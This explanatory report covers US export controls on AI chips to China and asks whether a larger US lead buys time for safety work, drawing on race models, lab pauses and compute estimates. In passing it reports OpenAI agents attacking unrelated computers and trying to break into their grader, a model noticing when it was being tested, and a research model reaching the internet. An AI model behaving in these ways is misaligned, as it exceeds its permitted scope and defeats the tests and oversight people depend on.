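# US chip export controls on China: whether they slow dangerous AI development or shift it, and how that depends on Chinese cooperation

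## What do the chip controls restrict, and what is the dispute about?

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them. The controls began on 7 October 2022, under President Joe Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, has changed them many times since, mostly to close gaps and sometimes, under President Donald Trump, to let more chips through. Officials have defended the controls mainly as a way to keep American technology away from China's armed forces. Many people who work on the risks of AI care instead about how the controls affect safety. Some think the controls allow more time to make AI safe. Others think they make China less willing to cooperate on safety, and that safety requires this cooperation.

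### Why a few companies can restrict the supply

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers train a model by feeding it huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until its predictions improve. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model released in 2024, took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip at the time, can do almost 10¹⁵ of these a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train the model, while 16,000 of them, about the number Meta used, would need about ten weeks. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need more compute than that, and their developers need additional chips to run experiments and serve users.

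The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, and each can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. Makers therefore mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked in layers, beside the processor.

Chips differ in power, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the amount of compute one H100 provides. BIS uses its own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so by this measure it equals about 2.3 H100s.

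Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design many of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those designs. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's HBM. The factories depend on machines from a few other firms. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese and American companies such as Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials supply much of the other equipment.

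Several of these firms are outside the United States. The US government applies its controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, software or tools. It also needs its allies, and the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes part of the US rules issued that October as an apparent attempt to match those restrictions.

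### The rules since October 2022

The October 2022 rules, which BIS summarised in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered both the chips and China's ability to make its own. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or parts for a supercomputer. They also needed one to equip a factory in China making logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, and Americans needed one to help such a factory. For equipment going to Chinese-owned factories, BIS would start from a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse unless the applicant could show a good reason to approve.

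The 2022 ban covered Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and later the H800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The ban did not cover them because its limit depended partly on the speed of that exchange.

BIS closed this loophole in October 2023. It dropped exchange speed as a criterion and restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as weaker chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that without the second test, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match a restricted one. Chips had been reaching China through third countries, so BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. It also began to consider where a buyer's parent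 company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary now faced the same presumption of denial as the firm itself. When companies complained that the 2022 rules had come too suddenly, BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to memory. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted certain kinds of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and widened the range of foreign-made goods that BIS claims authority over. A Chinese company that can make a good processor still needs fast memory to go with it, so the rule affects China's own AI chips as well as Nvidia's.

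In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that the rule exempted, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Many other countries would have received chips up to a national cap, and small buyers, of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, would have needed no licence. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep them private, but not those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". In May 2025 the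 Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits on sales to China. The administration halted its sale in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and announced in August that it would take 15% of the revenue (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

The H200 followed in January 2026. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and better memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP whose memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which the 2023 restriction starts. According to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China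 gets the greenlight*, Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

Many of the licence conditions protect American customers. Sales to China must not delay US orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve US buyers. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer may not put the chips to military use and must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

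The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200 for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the policy to add about 100 applications a year. Few of the chips have reached China since.

Chinese companies had meanwhile found another way to use American chips, through remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad over a network instead of importing them. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, since the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing capacity to China.

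On 19 November 2026, the week Trump travelled to China, BIS put into force an interim final rule against this, which binds companies before the agency has dealt with public comments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to their combined access, whether at one site or across several linked ones.

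Dividing the threshold of 12 million by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed it. That many chips fit in 95 eight-chip servers and are a small fraction of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The threshold counts only the compute that restricted companies can access, so an operator in France with 10,000 H100s could rent 757 of them to Chinese firms without exceeding it. The table combines the National Law Review's conversions with the licence policy of January 2026.

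| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP | Licence policy for direct export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case, with conditions |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case, with conditions |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

The same rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. Buyers headquartered in the United States or with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now fall under such a requirement. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

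Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to wording quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide case by case and has not explained how it will weigh applications, so it is too early to tell whether the rule will end most of this trade or allow it to continue under licence.

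The rule does not cover compute rented inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and that Congress has not passed one. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that read those rules differently to report themselves.

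### What the government wants from them

In 2022, BIS gave mostly military reasons for the controls. It wrote that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. A year later, it added that developers train AI models on these chips, that the models help to design and operate weapons, and that China wants to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. BIS called its approach "calibrated" and said it did not want to interfere unduly with ordinary trade.

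Officials also described a broader aim of keeping a technological lead. At a briefing six days after the first rules came out, BIS linked them to a statement by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). Economic aims became more visible under Trump. The H200 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions give American buyers priority. BIS gave a narrower reason for the November 2026 rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying it was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting access remotely. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

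The official documents support two different readings of the controls' aim: keeping chips from China's military, or keeping the whole country behind in AI. Even the American law firm Covington, in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), described the first rules as a new approach to "technology containment". Containment in the full sense means holding back a rival state's development as a whole, and Beijing reads the controls that way.

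BIS does not list buying time for safety work among its aims in these documents. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accept certain safety and security measures. That purpose concerns who gets the technology, not slowing development so that safety work can keep up. The argument that the controls buy time comes mainly from researchers and advocates outside government. They could still be right, since a policy can have good effects that policymakers did not intend. But a government that wants the largest possible lead may not want to give up any of it to proceed more cautiously.

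### The two claims

The time claim is that the controls leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have, which delays Chinese frontier models and lengthens the US lead, and that people use the added months for safety work they would not otherwise have done. The lead here is the number of months by which the best US models precede Chinese models of equal capability. Every step has to hold for the claim to be true. If American companies use a longer lead only to get further ahead, the controls have helped the United States compete but have not provided extra time for safety work.

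The cooperation claim has two parts. The first is that the controls make China less willing to work with the United States on AI safety, because Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China. The second is that safety depends on some measures that cannot work without China, such as a shared limit on how fast either country builds more capable models, with inspections to check that both comply. Someone who thinks American companies can make AI safe on their own could accept the first part and still not worry much about it.

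The claim that the controls slow Chinese AI and the claim that they make an agreement with Beijing less likely both rest on a comparison with a world in which the controls never existed, which nobody can observe. Chinese models might trail American ones for reasons unrelated to chips, and Beijing might refuse an agreement whatever Washington sells it. Both claims can also be true, in which case the size of each effect matters. If the controls delayed Chinese models by six months but prevented an agreement that would have slowed both countries for three years, they would do more harm than good. If Beijing would never have signed, the delay would not have sacrificed any cooperation.

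People also mean different things by "dangerous AI development", and the controls look better or worse depending on which they have in mind.

Loss of control is the danger that a very capable model pursues goals its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop it. Alignment work tries to prevent this by making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. The danger arises wherever the most capable models are, so it arises first in the United States as long as American companies lead. Restricting China's chips can reduce this danger only indirectly, for instance if American developers feel less hurried and take more care.

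Misuse is a different kind of danger, in which a model does what a criminal or terrorist wants. The risk depends on how capable the model is and who can get it. Open-weight models are a particular worry because a developer cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. Chip controls can delay the training of such a model, but they can do little once it is released, because a few chips are enough to run it.

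BIS talks most about military use. A model that guides missiles may do exactly what the officers who ordered it want, which is why it is dangerous to their opponents. For this kind of danger, it matters a great deal which country falls behind, whereas a model that escapes its developers' control could harm everyone, whichever country built it. So the controls could limit China's military use of AI, as the government intends, and do nothing about loss of control. They could also reduce the risk of loss of control without limiting military use much, if the armed forces can do most of what they want with older chips.

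The controls may also shift AI development in several ways. Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips may turn to Chinese ones, which the memory and equipment rules are meant to prevent. They may rent chips abroad, a practice BIS targeted in November 2026. Or they may find methods that need less compute, such as distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Limits on chip sales don't directly restrict better methods, which help everyone who learns of them, including American laboratories.

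Development may also move to the United States. While demand for chips exceeds supply, an American company will probably buy the ones Nvidia cannot sell in China. People worried about China's military would see this as the policy working, but it may not help with the risk of losing control of AI, because the same risky training run may happen in the United States instead, perhaps sooner.

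## How could restricting China's chips buy time for making AI safe?

The argument is that restricting chips would leave China with less compute, which would lengthen the US lead. American developers could then slow down without a Chinese company overtaking them, and do more safety work before anyone builds a dangerous system.

Restricting China's chips lengthens the US lead only if frontier models keep needing more compute than Chinese developers can gather, and if better methods, rented chips and distillation don't make up the shortage. A country with far fewer chips in total can also still put enough of them into one training run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, raised this possibility when one of the largest American chip clusters held about 100,000 chips. China could match that, and perhaps keep up for some time afterwards. But if training runs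 kept growing on trend, a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030. In that case the controls would lengthen the lead mostly in later years, once training runs outgrow China's supply.

A longer lead results in a slowdown only if American developers know roughly how far ahead they are, trust that estimate, and choose to let the lead shrink. Restricting China's chips does not make them choose this.

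The last step assumes that researchers can do something useful with the extra time, and that their results reach Chinese developers, who will build equally capable models some months later. If American companies learn to control a certain kind of model and Chinese companies then build one without using the same methods, the danger is only delayed. So American developers would have to publish what they learn, or use the time to build defences.

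### Burning a lead

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith examines capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing or limiting AI development so that safety work can keep up. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, but he speaks only for himself in the essay. He calls restraint individual when one developer can do it alone. Collective restraint involves several developers, who slow down because they have agreed to or because a government makes them.

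Burning a lead is a form of individual restraint in which a developer that is far enough ahead slows down to work on safety while staying ahead. A developer could also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, for instance because it thinks the next step is too dangerous whatever its rivals do. Burning a lead requires no treaty, inspections or trust in Beijing. Carlsmith also thinks individual restraint is less likely than collective restraint to concentrate power over AI in a few hands. But a developer that burns its lead gains only as much time as it is ahead by, which may not be much if everyone is racing, even if only to get a lead they can burn later.

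Chip controls would lengthen the US lead over China, giving American developers more time to slow down and work on safety before China caught up. Suppose the lead would be 8 months without the controls and 18 months with them, and that Chinese developers advance at the same pace whatever the Americans do. American developers could then pause completely for 18 months instead of 8 before losing their lead. Or they could work at half speed, losing half a month of lead every month, for 36 months instead of 16. Either way, they would end up 18 months behind where an all-out race would have taken them, rather than 8. The controls therefore add at most 10 months for safety work, or less if developers keep some of the lead.

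| What American developers do | Delay with an 8-month lead (months) | Delay with an 18-month lead (months) | Months the controls add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the whole lead for safety | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Keep at least 12 months in reserve | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Use a quarter of the lead | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Delay by six weeks, however long the lead | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Keep racing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show the weakest part of the argument. The controls slow China, which is behind, so if American companies keep racing, the first dangerous system appears no later than it would have without the controls.

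The controls could still buy time by delaying Chinese models, even if nobody in the United States slowed down. A Chinese model with a given dangerous ability would appear 18 months after the American one instead of 8. In early 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which is very good at hacking. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes it as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, with a Chinese equivalent expected within months. A longer gap would give software companies more time to fix the flaws such a model can find before a Chinese developer releases an open-weight version. The extra time would help against misuse, but not much against loss of control.

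The assumption that Chinese developers keep a constant pace is probably too pessimistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that they learn a great deal from American companies. They distil American models, read American research, and buy training data at a lower price a few months after American companies do. It estimates that they would be about twice as far behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. In the extreme case where Chinese progress halved whenever American progress stopped, an 18-month lead would last through a 36-month halt.

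ChinaTalk adds that each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share of its chips sets a developer back less than one might expect. It cites an estimate that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, the Americans could give up half their compute and lose a little over three months of their lead.

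How American companies slow down also matters. If they delay only the public release of their models, Chinese developers have less to copy and the American lead may hold. But the models keep getting more capable inside the companies, and a model can escape its developer's control before its release.

Ten months could be well worth having even if making AI safe takes much longer, judging by a rough calculation from Carlsmith. Delay has a downside, because safe and very capable AI might save many lives and protect humanity from other catastrophes. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe AI would end both risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two you count. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for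 at least the first few years of delay.

### Amodei's case for the controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported the controls throughout, but his reasons have changed. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just come close to the best American models at a much lower cost, leading many people to conclude that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that costs had been falling for everyone, he guessed by a factor of four a year, and that this doesn't reduce the demand for chips because companies spend the savings on better models.

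He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. He wrote that the controls could not stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, because smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade, but that hiding ten or a hundred billion would be hard. If China got millions of chips, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time.

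Amodei said the aim of the controls was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and he suggested that a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. A country trying to make its lead last this way would speed up while it was ahead. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department in support of the AI Diffusion Rule, similarly said that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

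In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

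He also argued that extra time had become more useful since 2023, when people proposed a pause. He thought a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and researchers could not have learned much from them about how dangerous AI behaves. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can study it. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

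Amodei proposes using chip controls to gain time for making AI safe. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he argued that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to provide "breathing room". NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that this echoes the Biden administration's language. But unlike Jake Sullivan, who wanted a large lead for its own sake, Amodei wants to use part of it to slow down.

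*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists measures that include restricting chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access, and protecting models from theft. Amodei believes these could widen the US lead over the next three to five years, which does not fit well with his fear of a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, American companies will have roughly their current lead to use up when they first need to slow down for safety, and new controls will mostly help later.

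By November, Amodei had turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also still wanted to keep the export controls while seeking safety cooperation with China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

### Why a closer race is more dangerous

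Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) why developers in a close race might neglect safety. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the level of care the team chose.

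A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of care, *s*, depends on its margin over the second team, Δ, and on enmity, *e*:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

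If the margin is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its level of care as high as 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to cut corners. To win, the second team would have to cut its own care to just under 0.2, so its expected value would be just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the leader took any more care, the second team would do better by racing past it. With a margin of 0.3, the leader can raise its care to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%.

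Chip controls would work in this model by increasing the margin, but enmity matters just as much. If the controls also made each side more afraid of the other winning, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's care would be 0.3 divided by 0.75, which is 0.4 again, so the larger margin would not have improved safety.

How much time the leading company has to make AI safe depends on its lead over its nearest rival, whichever country that rival is in. Suppose the best American company has a capability of 0.9, the next American company 0.85 and the best Chinese company 0.7. Chip controls might push the Chinese company down to 0.5, but the leader's margin would still be 0.05. Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this example is close to the real situation.

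Armstrong and his colleagues also found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely, so the controls might also help by keeping some developers out of the race altogether. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends the controls on these grounds, arguing that existential risk grows as more people become able to build powerful AI. But it expresses doubt that safety requires holding back Chinese frontier models yet, since today's frontier models seem well short of dangerous.

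The model assumes one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and copy each other's ideas. It also assumes that every team knows carelessness can end in disaster, which some real developers may not believe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader may pause while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but reducing its chip supply does not have the same effect.

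### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

American companies did slow some of their work in 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided it needed better alignment, and better security for the model's trained parameters, before training the next generation. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he will extend the delay if the safety work has not progressed enough by January.

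The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous AI, and got a median of only 2 to 3 days. The main reason, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is that Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can still use existing models to run experiments and find better methods, which will presumably improve the next training run. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, but even a delay several times as long would last only days or weeks.

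Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. This could matter more, because the wait recurs with every model. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI research accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

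Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay the arrival of AI far beyond human ability by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had asked for an extra year or two.

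These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but not how much safety work gets done in the meantime. The amount of safety work could increase more if a company also puts more people on it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Some of the six weeks was also for protecting the model against theft, which helps preserve the lead.

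Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining and that the company alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, so it probably did delay something. The same post describes a larger sacrifice, in which Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This delayed the model's release, but Anthropic could keep working on its next models in the meantime.

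OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI used the second pause to improve containment, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

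80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) credits OpenAI for pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks when it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. But Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

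So companies have been willing to accept delays of weeks, and perhaps months in the case of Mythos, mostly in response to a particular model, security weakness or incident. The delays were also small compared with the companies' pace. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubles its speed and then delays one stage of training by six weeks is still moving much faster than before.

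### Who could make American companies slow down?

A company that slows down for safety may keep its lead over China and still lose customers, investors and researchers to an American rival. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

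On this view, chip controls can't buy much time, because American companies will use up any lead in competing with one another. Supporters of the controls can reply that a government could slow all the American companies at once. No company would then lose ground to a domestic rival, and the lead over China would limit how far they could slow down. In the example with capabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7, if a law bound both American companies, the margin that mattered would be the one over the Chinese company, which chip controls can increase.

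Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic about both. States exist partly to solve problems that private companies cannot coordinate to solve themselves, and he would require AI developers to prove their systems safe at least as thoroughly as nuclear power or commercial aviation companies must. He also warns that one country can only restrain itself so far while another is less restrained. A longer lead allows more restraint. Zvi, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the United States already has a fair amount of room for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that the country can take reasonable precautions now, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that the United States would not necessarily need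 an agreement with China in order to regulate.

A lead over China keeps regulation possible, but lawmakers still have to pass it. President Trump has called efforts to have his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The White House has accepted some outside oversight, and Amodei says its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside AI companies. Evaluators can tell a government when to slow companies down, but the government would still have to do it.

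A longer lead might not make many officials more willing to slow down. Several people in Washington told Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down by putting it further ahead. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. Benchmarks had consistently put Chinese models behind American ones for a year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or might win. If officials always want a bigger reserve than they have, they will hold every month the controls add in reserve and use none of it to slow down. In the table's terms, an official who wants 12 months in reserve when the lead is 8 may want 24 when the lead is 18.

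One could test this by asking supporters of the controls to say in advance how large a US lead would be enough for them to back a slowdown, and what they would have companies do with the time. This commitment would also make the case for the controls much stronger, because it would connect the chip restrictions to safety work. Amodei comes closest to making one. He proposes a specific waiting period but doesn't tie it to the size of the lead.

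Even the longest lead the United States could achieve may be too short. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. He would have the United States proceed only if negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to hold China back.

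## How much computing power have the controls kept from China?

Chinese companies get compute by legally importing foreign chips, buying chips made in China, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips in data centres abroad. By the end of 2025, these sources had probably given them between 2 and 5 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide.

The computing power China would have had without the controls is harder to estimate. Under mid-range assumptions, the controls had cut China's computing power by only about a quarter by then, because Chinese-made, smuggled and rented chips had replaced most of what China could not import. Under other assumptions, the cut was almost zero or about half.

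### Adding up the four sources

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated each source of China's computing power separately, with a 90% range for each, and reached a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
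| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. About a quarter of the legally imported compute came from the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100, so in their first year the controls barely reduced the processing power Chinese buyers could get. Nearly half came from about 1.5 million H20s. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing power, but its memory is fast, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than an H100 at inference, the work of running a finished model for users. A count in H100-equivalents therefore understates what H20s can do.

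The same count may overstate the computing power of Chinese-made chips, because ChinaTalk relied on their specifications and it is unclear how well they perform in practice. Huawei's chips provided more than three-quarters of that computing power, and chips from companies such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, provided the rest.

The author estimated the number of rented chips by adding up the clusters he knew about from tender documents and press reports, then allowing for others that nobody has found. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, but none would say.

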